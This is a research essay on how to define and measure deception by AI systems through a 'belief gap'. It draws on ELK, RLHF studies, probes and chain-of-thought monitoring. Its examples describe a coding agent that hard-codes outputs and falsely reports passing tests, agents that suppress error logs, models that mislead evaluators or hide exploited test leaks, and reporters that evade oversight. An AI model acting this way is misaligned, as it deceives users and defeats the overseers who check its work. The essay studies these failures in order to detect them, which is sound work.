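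*Lying, deception, and related concepts* discusses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, which involves indifference to whether one's statements are true. Suppose the agent never checks its work and gives its fix a probability of q = 0.5 of working, but announces that the bug is fixed because it expects this to raise the user's confidence to 0.90. The belief gap is 0.40, so this definition covers the case, though one that required the agent to believe the claim false would not. If the agent happens to have better grounds, with q = 0.95, the same careless announcement leaves a gap of only 0.05. The indifference becomes visible only over many cases. If q is 0.95 for half of the agent's fixes and 0.05 for the rest, and it always announces success, the average avoidable error is 0.3625. The definition does not apply to a system that forms no estimate of its own.

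### Does ignorance excuse a system?

An agent with a poor model of its users will rarely expect to mislead them, so it will rarely count as deceptive. Training on the definition could make this problem worse by rewarding agents for modeling their users poorly.

Suppose developers give the agent 1 point when the user accepts its code and subtract twice the avoidable error, which they calculate from the agent's internal prediction. With an accurate user model, "All 40 tests pass" gets 1 point and a penalty of 1.445, for a net score of -0.445, so the agent does better by giving a full account, which scores 0. If training distorts the user model until the predicted belief for that message is 0.10, the penalty falls to 0.005. The user's actual belief still ends up at 0.90, the user accepts the code, and the agent keeps almost the whole point. This can happen without the agent planning it, as long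 as the agent keeps its habit of sending reports that users accept while training removes the prediction that caused the penalty.

One reply is to impose a duty to predict. The system would be held responsible for the belief it could have predicted from the information it had, much as the law can hold people liable for careless statements as well as fraudulent ones. Developers could enforce this duty by also penalising the squared difference between the predicted and actual belief. If the user's actual belief is 0.90, an agent that predicts it accurately receives a total penalty of 0.7225, all of it for misleading her. An inaccurate prediction can reduce the total to no less than 0.361. The agent reaches that minimum by predicting 0.475, halfway between its own estimate and the user's belief. If developers weight accuracy nine times as heavily as the belief gap, the lowest possible total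 rises to 0.650.

A duty to predict the user's beliefs gives a system much less to gain from ignorance, but enforcing it requires measuring what the user actually believes, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Developers might manage with a sample of users, but only if those users behaved like everyone else and the system could not tell when its predictions would be checked. Demanding accurate predictions about a stranger who has typed one line would also be unfair. A system that fails this duty has been careless, which is a different fault from deception and may need a different remedy.

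The other reply is to add a second test, based on what the user actually believes, that holds the system responsible for false beliefs it causes whether or not it expected them. This test covers the confused manager, and a system can't pass it by knowing less about its users. But it does not show why the system misled anyone, and it counts misunderstandings that no reasonable speaker could have prevented. Any estimate of what the user believes can also be wrong, as the closest worked example shows.

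### Measures that leave out the system's prediction

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight language models in four scenarios: the house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two negotiators dividing up books, hats and balls. In the first three, the experimenters fix five facts as true or false. After every message, the model that tracks the listener's beliefs estimates which of the five the listener accepts, and the belief misalignment score is the number of mistaken beliefs added per message. The human ratings that the score closely matched came from 20 annotators.

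With no instruction to deceive, the models averaged 0.41 on the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Further training to follow instructions had mixed effects. The larger Llama model's score in the house sale rose from 0.20 to 0.67, while the smaller one's score in the nutrition task fell from 0.44 to 0.13. Using the score, a second test on belief, as a training penalty can change behaviour considerably. When the researchers trained the smaller model this way, it scored 0.11 in the house sale, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53.

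Its absolute values are harder to interpret. Before rescaling, scores in the house sale generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer no better or worse informed would score about 0.67, and an average of 0.41 would mean that buyers usually learned something true. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of turns, matches the average share of messages that a judge model labelled deceptive, so it does not appear to be based on listeners' beliefs.

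In one of the published dialogues, the score gives a sensible verdict for the wrong reasons because the guesses about belief go wrong. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity lacks the staff a donor might expect and has not yet helped 100 children. The score is 0.25, which the researchers attribute to these omissions. But by their own figures, the donor was wrong about both facts before the worker said anything, so neither adds to the score. The increase comes entirely from the final guess, in which the donor suddenly believes that the charity has high administrative costs and doubts that it plans a community kitchen. The worker had no reason to want the donor to believe either, and had talked about the kitchen throughout.

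The experiments did not establish that the speakers expected false beliefs. In the paper's formal model, the speaker knows how the listener will respond, but the researchers never measured what the language models predicted. Some prompts told the speaker to lie, which makes it more plausible that the speaker expected false beliefs in those conditions.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) take a more theoretical approach in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models, in cases where the people giving feedback see only part of what the system did. In RLHF, people compare or rate a system's outputs, developers usually train a reward model to imitate those judgments, and the system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

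They describe the evaluator by a belief function, B, which gives the probability of each possible course of events given what the evaluator observed. The evaluator rewards a course of events by how good it seems under B. When it seems better than it was, the difference is the overestimation error. A system shows "deceptive inflation", compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the evaluator. They prove that if standard RLHF picks a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification" (giving up real performance to reassure the evaluator) or both, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and observations that follow predictably from what happened.

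In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. An evaluator who sees a clean log cannot tell whether the agent skipped an installation or tried it and hid the failure. If the evaluator considers a hidden failure unlikely enough, the feedback teaches the agent to suppress errors. In simulations, the agent switched between suppressing errors and logging normally at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

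Lang and colleagues' belief function, B, is part of the researchers' model of the evaluator, and their definition does not require the system to predict or intend anything. The simulated agents learned a value for each action from rewards that reflected the evaluator's beliefs, without separately predicting those beliefs, so they illustrate misleading behaviour without a user model. Developers can still use B to improve training. When the researchers built the correct B into the learning process, the agent found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed. For realistic tasks, developers would have to estimate B, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) further develops the theory of models of human beliefs.

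Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for the effect with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. They approved more outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For incorrect programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

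Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training produced this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design. When Chandna and colleagues used full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They tested only one of the two question-answering setups and did not repeat the human study. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task but did not rerun that training.

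The evaluators in the original study were misled, but nobody showed that the models expected them to be. A model that has learned that statistics and quotations earn reward will use them whether or not it predicts what readers will believe. The shortened stories also make it doubtful that the question-answering model knew its answers were wrong. It had two options and too little of the story to choose between them, so a reasonable estimate of the chance that either was right would be about 0.5, and its confident arguments look more like bluffing than lying. Wen and colleagues found that a probe did little better than chance on their own model, although it had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted coding flaws in another. Such a probe would have nothing to detect if the model did not know it was wrong.

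*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies this indifference. It compares models before and after RLHF and reports that the training systematically makes their output more indifferent to truth. It also assesses how far different forms of bullshit could lead users into poor decisions, an effect a model could have without predicting what any user would believe.

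## How does the user model relate to the human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge?

To calculate a belief gap, an investigator has to extract both a system's own estimate, q, and the belief it predicts in the user, b. Research on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is about how to extract numbers like q. ELK researchers worry mainly that a readout meant to give the system's view will give a person's view instead. This proposal needs a readout of a person's view as well, because that is what b should be.

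### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but she cannot operate the building well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it for her. The AI relies on a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search program looks for actions whose predicted video will look good.

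Some of these actions protect the diamond. Others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The videos look the same, so the search is no more likely to pick the actions that work. However, the predictor could hardly predict the video from a tampered camera without representing the tampering somehow. This is latent knowledge, which is information that the predictor uses but that doesn't appear in its output. The owner could install more cameras, but a good enough search might find a plan that fools all of them.

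Christiano and colleagues would rather get the information from the predictor. They add a *reporter*, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. To train it, people label cases where they can be sure what happened, for instance because a weak AI was operating the vault and any tampering was obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a plan is too complicated for anyone to follow.

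### Two reporters that fit the same data

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of the known variables, one can use the net to calculate how likely each value of the unknown ones is. The two nets may divide up the world differently. The human's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

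A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into the human's. It finds the points where the predictor represents a diamond, checks whether they lie inside the vault, and sets the human's variable to match. Its answer is what the human *should* believe, given what the predictor represents. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person *would* conclude from them. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

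In the training cases, people can see what happened and would believe the correct answer, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues think developers could probably make such mistakes rare enough, but even perfect labels would not determine which reporter the training produces.

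Harder training cases rule out some human simulators but not all. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to trick other people, and then labels the results. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates an exceptionally thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could devise, will fail only when the AI finds a trick that no person would have thought of. "Human simulator" therefore covers a range of simulated people, from the careless to the very well informed, and which of them a readout has learned matters a good deal for the belief gap.

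An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives both reporters as short programs for a toy world, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move about. Let P(s) be the probability that the predictor gives to a course of events s. The direct translator adds up the probability of every course of events in which the object is really there:

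q = Σ P(s) × (1 if the object is there in s, 0 if it is not)

The human simulator uses a person's belief in place of the 1 or 0:

h = Σ P(s) × (the belief a person would form from what she sees in s)

If that person is the user, h equals b, the average predicted belief in the definition of deception. Christiano and colleagues gave the second program as an example of what a reporter should not do.

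### Which one would training find?

Christiano had drawn a similar contrast in an earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The post describes a hypothetical AI that does a job, such as making money, and also answers questions about the world. Developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably. Under the *intended policy*, the AI translates what it knows into ordinary language. Under the *instrumental policy*, it gives whatever answer will score well, which may be the answer a person would give.

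The post mentions two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, that policy benefits from predictable errors in the labels. Second, an AI that already has to predict people for its job can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas it may have to build the translation from scratch.

This second reason complicates measuring belief gaps, because a precise b requires a good user model, which a readout of q could use as a ready-made human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think some such reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together. They don't think preventing it would solve the problem, though, because a reporter can also learn to model people from its own training data. Learning to model people may still be simpler than translating from a very large and unfamiliar Bayes net.

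A reporter can be a human simulator without wanting approval. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that a human simulator works out answers for itself, much as a person would, instead of looking them up in the predictor. It gets hard questions wrong because it can't work out the answers. If that is right, training the reporter to be more honest would do nothing, since it already gives the best answer it has. The post also suggests that the predictor may contain information about what people think that is easier to translate than its information about the world. In that case b would be easier to read out than q, and a reporter searching for q could easily find b first.

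Christiano and colleagues found a version of this when they tried rewarding reporters for relying on early stages of the predictor's computation. They reasoned that the predictor must predict what happens to the diamond before it can predict what the camera will show. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor can tell that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but can't yet tell whether it will be. A reporter rewarded for answering early can learn to say "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is there or that the owner will think so. It would usually give the system's own estimate, but would report the owner's predicted belief when the owner is certain to be fooled.

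### Swapping the two numbers

The belief gap needs a direct translation for q and a prediction of human belief for b. Each is the wrong answer for the other. If an investigator trains both readouts on cases in which the user understood what had happened, q and b are nearly equal throughout, and either readout may have learned to return the other's number. For the message "All 40 tests pass", there are four possible results:

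| The readout of q returns | The readout of b returns | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| The system's estimate, 0.05 | The predicted belief, 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The predicted belief, 0.90 | The predicted belief, 0.90 | 0 |
| The system's estimate, 0.05 | The system's estimate, 0.05 | 0 |
| The predicted belief, 0.90 | The system's estimate, 0.05 | −0.85 |

Only the top row is correct. In the bottom row, the squared score of 0.7225 is right by accident, but the sign suggests that the agent is hiding a success.

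The human simulator, in the second row, gives a gap of zero whatever the agent says. Both readouts return 0.40 if the agent says nothing and 0.06 if it gives a full account. This does little harm with the full account, where the real gap is only 0.01, but with the test report the real gap is 0.85. The measurement is therefore badly wrong just when the user is fooled. Training an agent to keep the measured gap small would put no pressure on it to be honest, because the measured gap would be zero even when the agent deceived the user.

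For the measured gap to be exactly zero, the simulated person must see what the user sees and reason as she does. Often they will differ. Writing h for the simulated person's belief,

b − h = (b − q) − (h − q).

The measured gap equals the real gap minus the amount by which the simulated person is misled. The table shows the measured gap for several simulated people, using invented values for h.

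| What the simulated person sees | What the user is told | h | b | Real gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's message | "All 40 tests pass" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| The message and the code, with the trick in plain view | "All 40 tests pass" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The message and the code, with the trick well disguised | "All 40 tests pass" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
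| Only the test results | The full account | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.79 |

A simulated reviewer who reads the code and spots the trick gives almost the right answer, so a human simulator can still serve as a cheap substitute for a careful reviewer. It stops being useful when the trick would fool the reviewer too. The last row shows a false alarm. The agent has told the user everything, but the simulated person has seen only passing tests, so the agent appears to be hiding a fix that works.

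This affects who should label the training data. Developers often want raters who resemble their users, which is sensible for b but the worst choice for q, because a readout that learns to imitate those raters will share the users' blind spots. Experts with the code, the logs and plenty of time would be better raters for q, though a human simulator trained on their answers would still miss whatever they would miss.

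### Is the user's belief any easier to read?

What the user will believe is itself a hidden fact, so a readout of b can go wrong in the same way as a readout of q. *A naive alignment strategy* includes "what is Bob thinking right now?" among its sample questions. Suppose overseers label the training data by guessing what users would believe after each message. A readout could fit those labels by returning the system's own prediction of the user's belief, or by returning what an overseer would guess.

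In the running example, the agent predicts that the user will be 90% confident, while overseers who have never met her might guess 70%. If the readout returns 0.70, it is an outside model of the user, even though its input comes from inside the system. With a correct readout of q, the measured gap would then be 0.65 instead of 0.85. If the readout of q also imitates the overseers, the gap measures only how far they expect the user's opinion to differ from their own, which they could have told the developers directly.

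A good reply is that developers can ask users what they believe, so overseers need not guess. A user who has been fooled can report that she is 90% sure the bug is fixed just as easily as one who is right. Scoring readouts against these answers separates the system's prediction from both alternatives. A readout that returned q would score badly whenever users were wrong about the bug, and one that returned the overseers' guesses would score badly whenever they had misjudged the users. Developers could collect examples from ordinary mistakes, or run experiments where they hide faults in a program and tell participants afterwards.

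Labels for q are harder to get in the cases that matter. The nearest equivalent to a label is the truth about whether the bug is fixed, and nobody can supply that when a trick has fooled everyone who could check. Asking the system doesn't help, because the developers are still trying to establish whether it is honest.

But the labels for b have their own weakness, because users report their actual belief, u, while the readout is supposed to return the belief that the system predicted. A readout trained to minimise squared error on users' reports will tend towards the average report across cases it cannot tell apart. If the system predicts people well, that average is close to b. If it predicts them badly, the readout will learn to correct the system's mistakes. For example, the agent expected the sceptical engineer to end up at 0.90, but she ended up at 0.10. After training on enough engineers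 like her, the readout might return 0.10. The measured gap would then fall to 0.05, which would almost completely hide the agent's failed attempt to deceive her.

Developers can partly address this by using a readout, usually a small probe, that is too simple to model people and can only report what the system already represents. They can also test whether the readout's value explains the agent's behavior. If the agent chose the test report because it expected the engineer to believe it, a value of 0.90 would explain that choice, but 0.10 would not.

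People's reports are imperfect too, since few users have a probability in mind until someone asks for one. But this is a familiar difficulty in measuring opinion, and overcoming it doesn't require the developer to know something that everyone else has missed. The second-level problem looks manageable with well-chosen users, but reading out q still requires solving the original one.

### Using predicted belief to catch a human simulator

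If b is easier to obtain, it might help expose a bad readout of q. Some entrants suggested something close to this in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center, which had published the SmartVault problem, offered prizes for ELK solutions. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all, from 197 proposals. It groups the main proposals by the counterexamples that the Center thought would defeat them.

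One group of proposals, which received honourable mentions, would penalise a reporter for being useful in working out what a human will believe. A human simulator has to contain a description of how people reason, and a direct translator does not need one. The proposals differed in how they would detect it:

- train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and see how well it does;
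- measure how much one has to alter the reporter before it predicts human behaviour well;
- look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model already known to predict people.

The test has to use something other than the training questions, because a good reporter and a good predictor of people give the same answers to those. It could use questions people are unsure about, or ask how uncertain people would say they are.

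The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an *obfuscated* human simulator. Cryptographers study ways of scrambling a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can learn anything useful from its workings. A scrambled human simulator would still answer 0.90 in the running example, but another model could not extract a general description of human reasoning from it. It would be more complicated than a plain human simulator, but if direct translation is complicated enough, it could still be simpler than direct translation, and training that favours simplicity would produce it. Simpler kinds of scrambling than the strongest would be enough to defeat each of the proposals.

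How much this matters depends on the goal. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the AI reasons, so a single plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. The counterexample doesn't show that ordinary training would scramble anything. An investigator who finds a working model of the user inside a finished readout has learned something important. Finding none is weaker evidence, and weaker still if training penalised reporters for containing one.

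Scrambling a program doesn't change its answers, so an investigator can compare the two readouts' answers without looking inside either one. The investigator can hold the agent's evidence about the bug constant and change only the message. When the full account replaces the test report, the predicted belief should fall from 0.90 to 0.06, while q should stay at 0.05. If the readout of q moves too, it is probably following the user's belief. The investigator doesn't need to know whether the bug is fixed to run this test. The test would miss a readout that simulates a reviewer who sees the code but ignores the message, because that reviewer's opinion wouldn't change either.

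The opposite test keeps what the user sees fixed and changes the facts, which should change q but not b. Other entrants in the competition proposed rewarding reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use irrelevant details of the predictor's state to pick at random among the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without being more accurate. With coding agents, experimenters can rule this out for tricks they know how to set up. They can prepare two versions of a project that both pass all 40 tests, one with a real fix and one with copied answers, and check that the readout of q is higher for the real fix. But a readout that simulates a sufficiently thorough reviewer would also pass this test.

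Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical pattern that might reveal a human simulator. Suppose a harmless-looking action lets the vault's AI tamper with the camera 49% of the time, although people would put the chance at 1%, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond will look safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person watching one of these would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely, because she considers them equally rare. Across all the videos, the human simulator reports about a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost never both together. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and treats the two as independent.

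Checking for such suspicious patterns could favor direct translation. But Christiano and colleagues also sketched how a bad reporter might adjust its answers to remove the patterns. This would take extra computation, but perhaps less than translating honestly.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* advises anyone who must act before the problem is solved to train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. It expects that reporters that do well in training but fail later will mostly fail by behaving like human simulators. When reporters disagree, the alarming answer therefore deserves more weight, even if only a minority give it. For the belief gap, this means using several readouts of q and taking the largest gap seriously. If nine readouts return 0.90 and one returns 0.05, somebody should read the code. The argument fails if training has rewarded any of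 the readouts for raising alarms, or just for differing from the rest.

The prize results left the general problem open. In the 2021 report, Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. A less ambitious solution might be enough for the belief gap, because measuring it requires the system's view on only a limited list of questions about its own work, such as whether the bug is fixed. A readout that fails only on tricks beyond any human reviewer would still catch a great deal.

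### Systems that do not model people

Human simulators and manipulation both draw on knowledge of people, so some researchers have asked whether AI systems could do without it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on systems that lack it. They imagine asking an advanced AI to design a city's transport system and getting plans that look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that appeals to its reviewers but works badly. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

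Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that programming errors would be more dangerous in a system that models people. With an accurate model of human psychology, a system could predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook, so a small fault could lead the system to manipulate people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models are hard to avoid, because useful tasks are difficult to specify without referring to what people want, and even a transport plan contains information about the people who will travel.

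A milder measure is to let the system model people in general but hide the details of how its evaluators judge answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest a limited version, in which developers train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that it cannot be sure what the evaluators can detect. This looks weak as a main defence. The system can learn how people reason from the labels that teach a reporter to answer questions, and from almost anything else that people have written or made. The developers would be relying on an increasingly capable system failing to work out a fixed set of facts.

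Removing the user model would make the belief gap impossible to measure, because there would be no b to read out. But if Kumar and Garrabrant are right, an agent without a user model is less likely to find messages that exploit the user. Developers of coding agents can't really choose to leave the user model out, because they start from language models trained on huge amounts of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificially generated world. They conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and developers of coding agents have only the first option.

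## Can what a model infers about its user be read out?

*Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, describes how quickly current models infer facts about the author of a text, and warns that users may not want a system to infer their gender, ethnicity or personal beliefs. These inferences matter for the belief gap because the predicted belief depends on them. The agent that told a manager it had "hard-coded the expected outputs" predicted b = 0.06 because it took her for a programmer. An investigator who could read that assumption would have good evidence that the agent had misjudged the manager rather than tried to deceive her.

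Traits such as age or occupation are easier to test than beliefs. People can state their own age, and it does not change with each message. But labels that describe the real user have the same weakness as users' reports of their beliefs, because they may not match what the system assumes. If the system assumes that a manager is a programmer, the readout should return "programmer".

### Asking, reading along, probing and decoding

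The easiest method is to ask the model. A researcher copies the conversation, adds a question such as "how much programming do you think I know?", and reads the answer. The user never sees the copy. But the model writes this answer for a new purpose, and the same training that shapes its other answers shapes this one. Developers often train models not to guess at personal traits, and a deceptive model would have reason to answer falsely.

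Some models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they reply, and a developer can read them. If the coding agent wrote "she isn't technical and won't open the file, so the test count should satisfy her", that sentence would show the developer the assumed trait, the predicted belief and the reason for the message. No probe reveals all three at once. Several things limit *monitorability*, the extent to which someone reading the chain of thought can find out what they need to know. A model can guess that a user is French and reply accordingly without writing the guess down. It may also leave out something that did affect its answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which models exploited leaked test cases for coding problems and did not disclose it, which is very close to the running example. And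 if developers penalise a model for writing that it means to mislead someone, they may teach it to keep misleading people without writing down that it means to. A developer who relies on the chain of thought would therefore have to measure its monitorability again after each round of training.

Probes use the activations directly. The researcher collects conversations in which the user's trait is known, runs the model on them, and records the activations at a chosen layer and position as a list of numbers, **h**. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum,

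score = **v** · **h** + c,

and training adjusts the weights **v** and the constant c until the score predicts the trait. The researcher tests the probe on conversations it has not seen. A probe is quick to train, but it answers only the question it was trained on.

A decoder is a second language model that answers questions about the first model in words. It receives the first model's activations in place of part of its own input, along with a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" It is trained to give answers that fit what the first model goes on to do. One decoder can take many questions, including some that its training did not cover. It is also far more capable than a probe, so it could make an inference that the first model never made.

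### The dashboard study

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, set out to show people what a chatbot assumes about them while they talk to it. They used Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available model from Meta, and studied four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To generate training data, they had language models play users with a given attribute in conversation with a chatbot.

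Chen and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes. The *reading probes* use the activations after an added question about the user, and they identified the attribute correctly in 94% to 98% of test conversations. The *control probes* use the activations at the end of the user's own message, with no added question, and were correct in 91% to 96%. The researchers took these results as evidence that the language model has a user model. They built a dashboard that displays the four readings beside the chat and lets the user change them.

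The control probes are more relevant for judging deception because they read the information present in the model when it was about to answer, whereas a prompt about the user may cause the model to infer something it would otherwise have ignored.

Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in a talk that October whether the probe for socioeconomic status had found "a world model or a word model". When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. It may be detecting something the model has inferred about the user, or only the presence of words associated with wealth.

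### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately classifiers could predict user attributes from the text of conversations alone. He trained them on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, between 2,900 and 4,500 for each attribute. Their only inputs were the frequencies of particular words, pairs of words, and strings of two to four characters in each conversation, not any language model's activations. He calls the accuracy of the best such classifier the *floor*. Always guessing the most common answer would score 0.25 for age, 0.50 for gender and 0.33 for the other two attributes.

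| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording of the whole conversation (95% interval) | Wording of the user's turns only | Wording, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 | no data |
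| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 | 0.90 |

All four reading probes fall within the range of uncertainty around the floor, and all four control probes score below it. The user's turns alone do as well as the whole conversation, so the clues are in what the simulated users write, not in how the chatbot treats them.

Activations can't contain more information about the user than the text from which the model computes them. A good enough text classifier could therefore match any probe, so a match by a very sophisticated one would mean little. This result is damaging because Garg's classifier is crude. It starts with no knowledge of language and learns only from the same few thousand labelled conversations. If counting words is enough, then a probe needs only a record in the activations of which words appeared, and any language model has to keep something like that.

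Garg also scores probes by how much of the remaining room they fill:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, here set to 1. For the reading probes this gives 0.11 for age, 0.27 for gender, 0.14 for socioeconomic status and −0.24 for education. With floors between 0.92 and 0.98 there is hardly any room to fill, and a difference of one or two points swings the result, so Garg prefers to compare the accuracies directly. The method does not dismiss every probe. For some probes that read whether a statement is true, and that other researchers had tested on a different kind of statement from the training set, the floor was 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97, which is 94% of the headroom.

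The last column of the table shows how the word classifier scores on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat after training on conversations written by GPT-3.5. Garg takes the lower scores as a sign that the classifier relies partly on the generating model's writing style. That fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained on Llama's own conversations does better, at 0.93 and 0.97. It fits gender less well, because training on Llama's own conversations gives only 0.77 there. Llama's simulated men and women may write more alike. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on both sources together, so the lower figures are not a fair baseline for the published accuracies either. If the probes were trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, tested on Llama's, and still scored 0.95 where the word classifier fell to 0.76, they would be picking up something more general than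 vocabulary.

These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. The simulated users were instructed to display their attribute, so their wording gave it away, and the accuracies would have been the same whether the model had a detailed picture of its user or none. Garg concludes that a proper test needs conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away. The attribute must still be inferable from the text. For example, a user might mention that she left school the year the Berlin Wall came down, in a set of conversations where people of all ages mention the Wall. A word counter could not work out her age from that, but a model that had worked it out might use it when she asks about pensions.

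### What steering adds

Accuracy only shows that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and watch what happens. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model writes its answer:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

A positive α raises the probe's score and a negative α lowers it. The score changes by α times the squared length of **v** even if the probe is useless, so the important test is whether the model's answers change as expected if its inference about the user had changed.

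Chen and colleagues found that changing a model's internal representation of its user changed its answers. They steered each attribute with their control probes, asked questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who was asking, and compared the replies. In one case, the model's answer about flights to Hawaii depended on the socioeconomic status they had set. A direction that only recorded which words had appeared might have had no such effect. Garg's reanalysis does not challenge this evidence, because his method does not test whether a model uses what a probe finds.

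Even a successful steering experiment doesn't rule out the word-model reading. Pushing activations towards "wealthy" might make words associated with wealth more likely, and an answer about flights would then drift towards luxury without the model representing anything about this user. A chauffeur who writes "I drive a Rolls-Royce all day for my boss" would help to separate the two explanations, because the words suggest wealth but the person is probably not wealthy. Steering also doesn't show whether the model uses that direction in ordinary conversation, and it may push activations further than any real conversation would. A better test is to remove the direction and see whether the answers stop varying with the user. The experiments also treat the user as belonging to one category or another, whereas a belief gap needs a probability.

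### What models assume their users want

Age and income have little to do with whether a user will believe a test report, but her reason for asking may matter more. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that chatbots flatter people partly because they interpret a request for an opinion as a request for comfort, so in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* they studied what models assume about users' intentions.

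They asked models for these assumptions in two ways. In the open-ended version, a model reads a user's message and lists its top three "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. In the structured version, it scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as seeking emotional support, validation or information, being right, and knowing more about the situation than the model does. The messages came from six datasets. Three contain personal problems on which models are known to flatter people, including posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The others contain trivia questions, questions based on false beliefs about cancer, and a sample of ordinary chatbot use.

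On the personal problems, the word "validation" appeared in 26% of the open-ended assumptions. On the forum posts, "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini's. On ordinary chatbot messages, the most common phrases were about creative writing.

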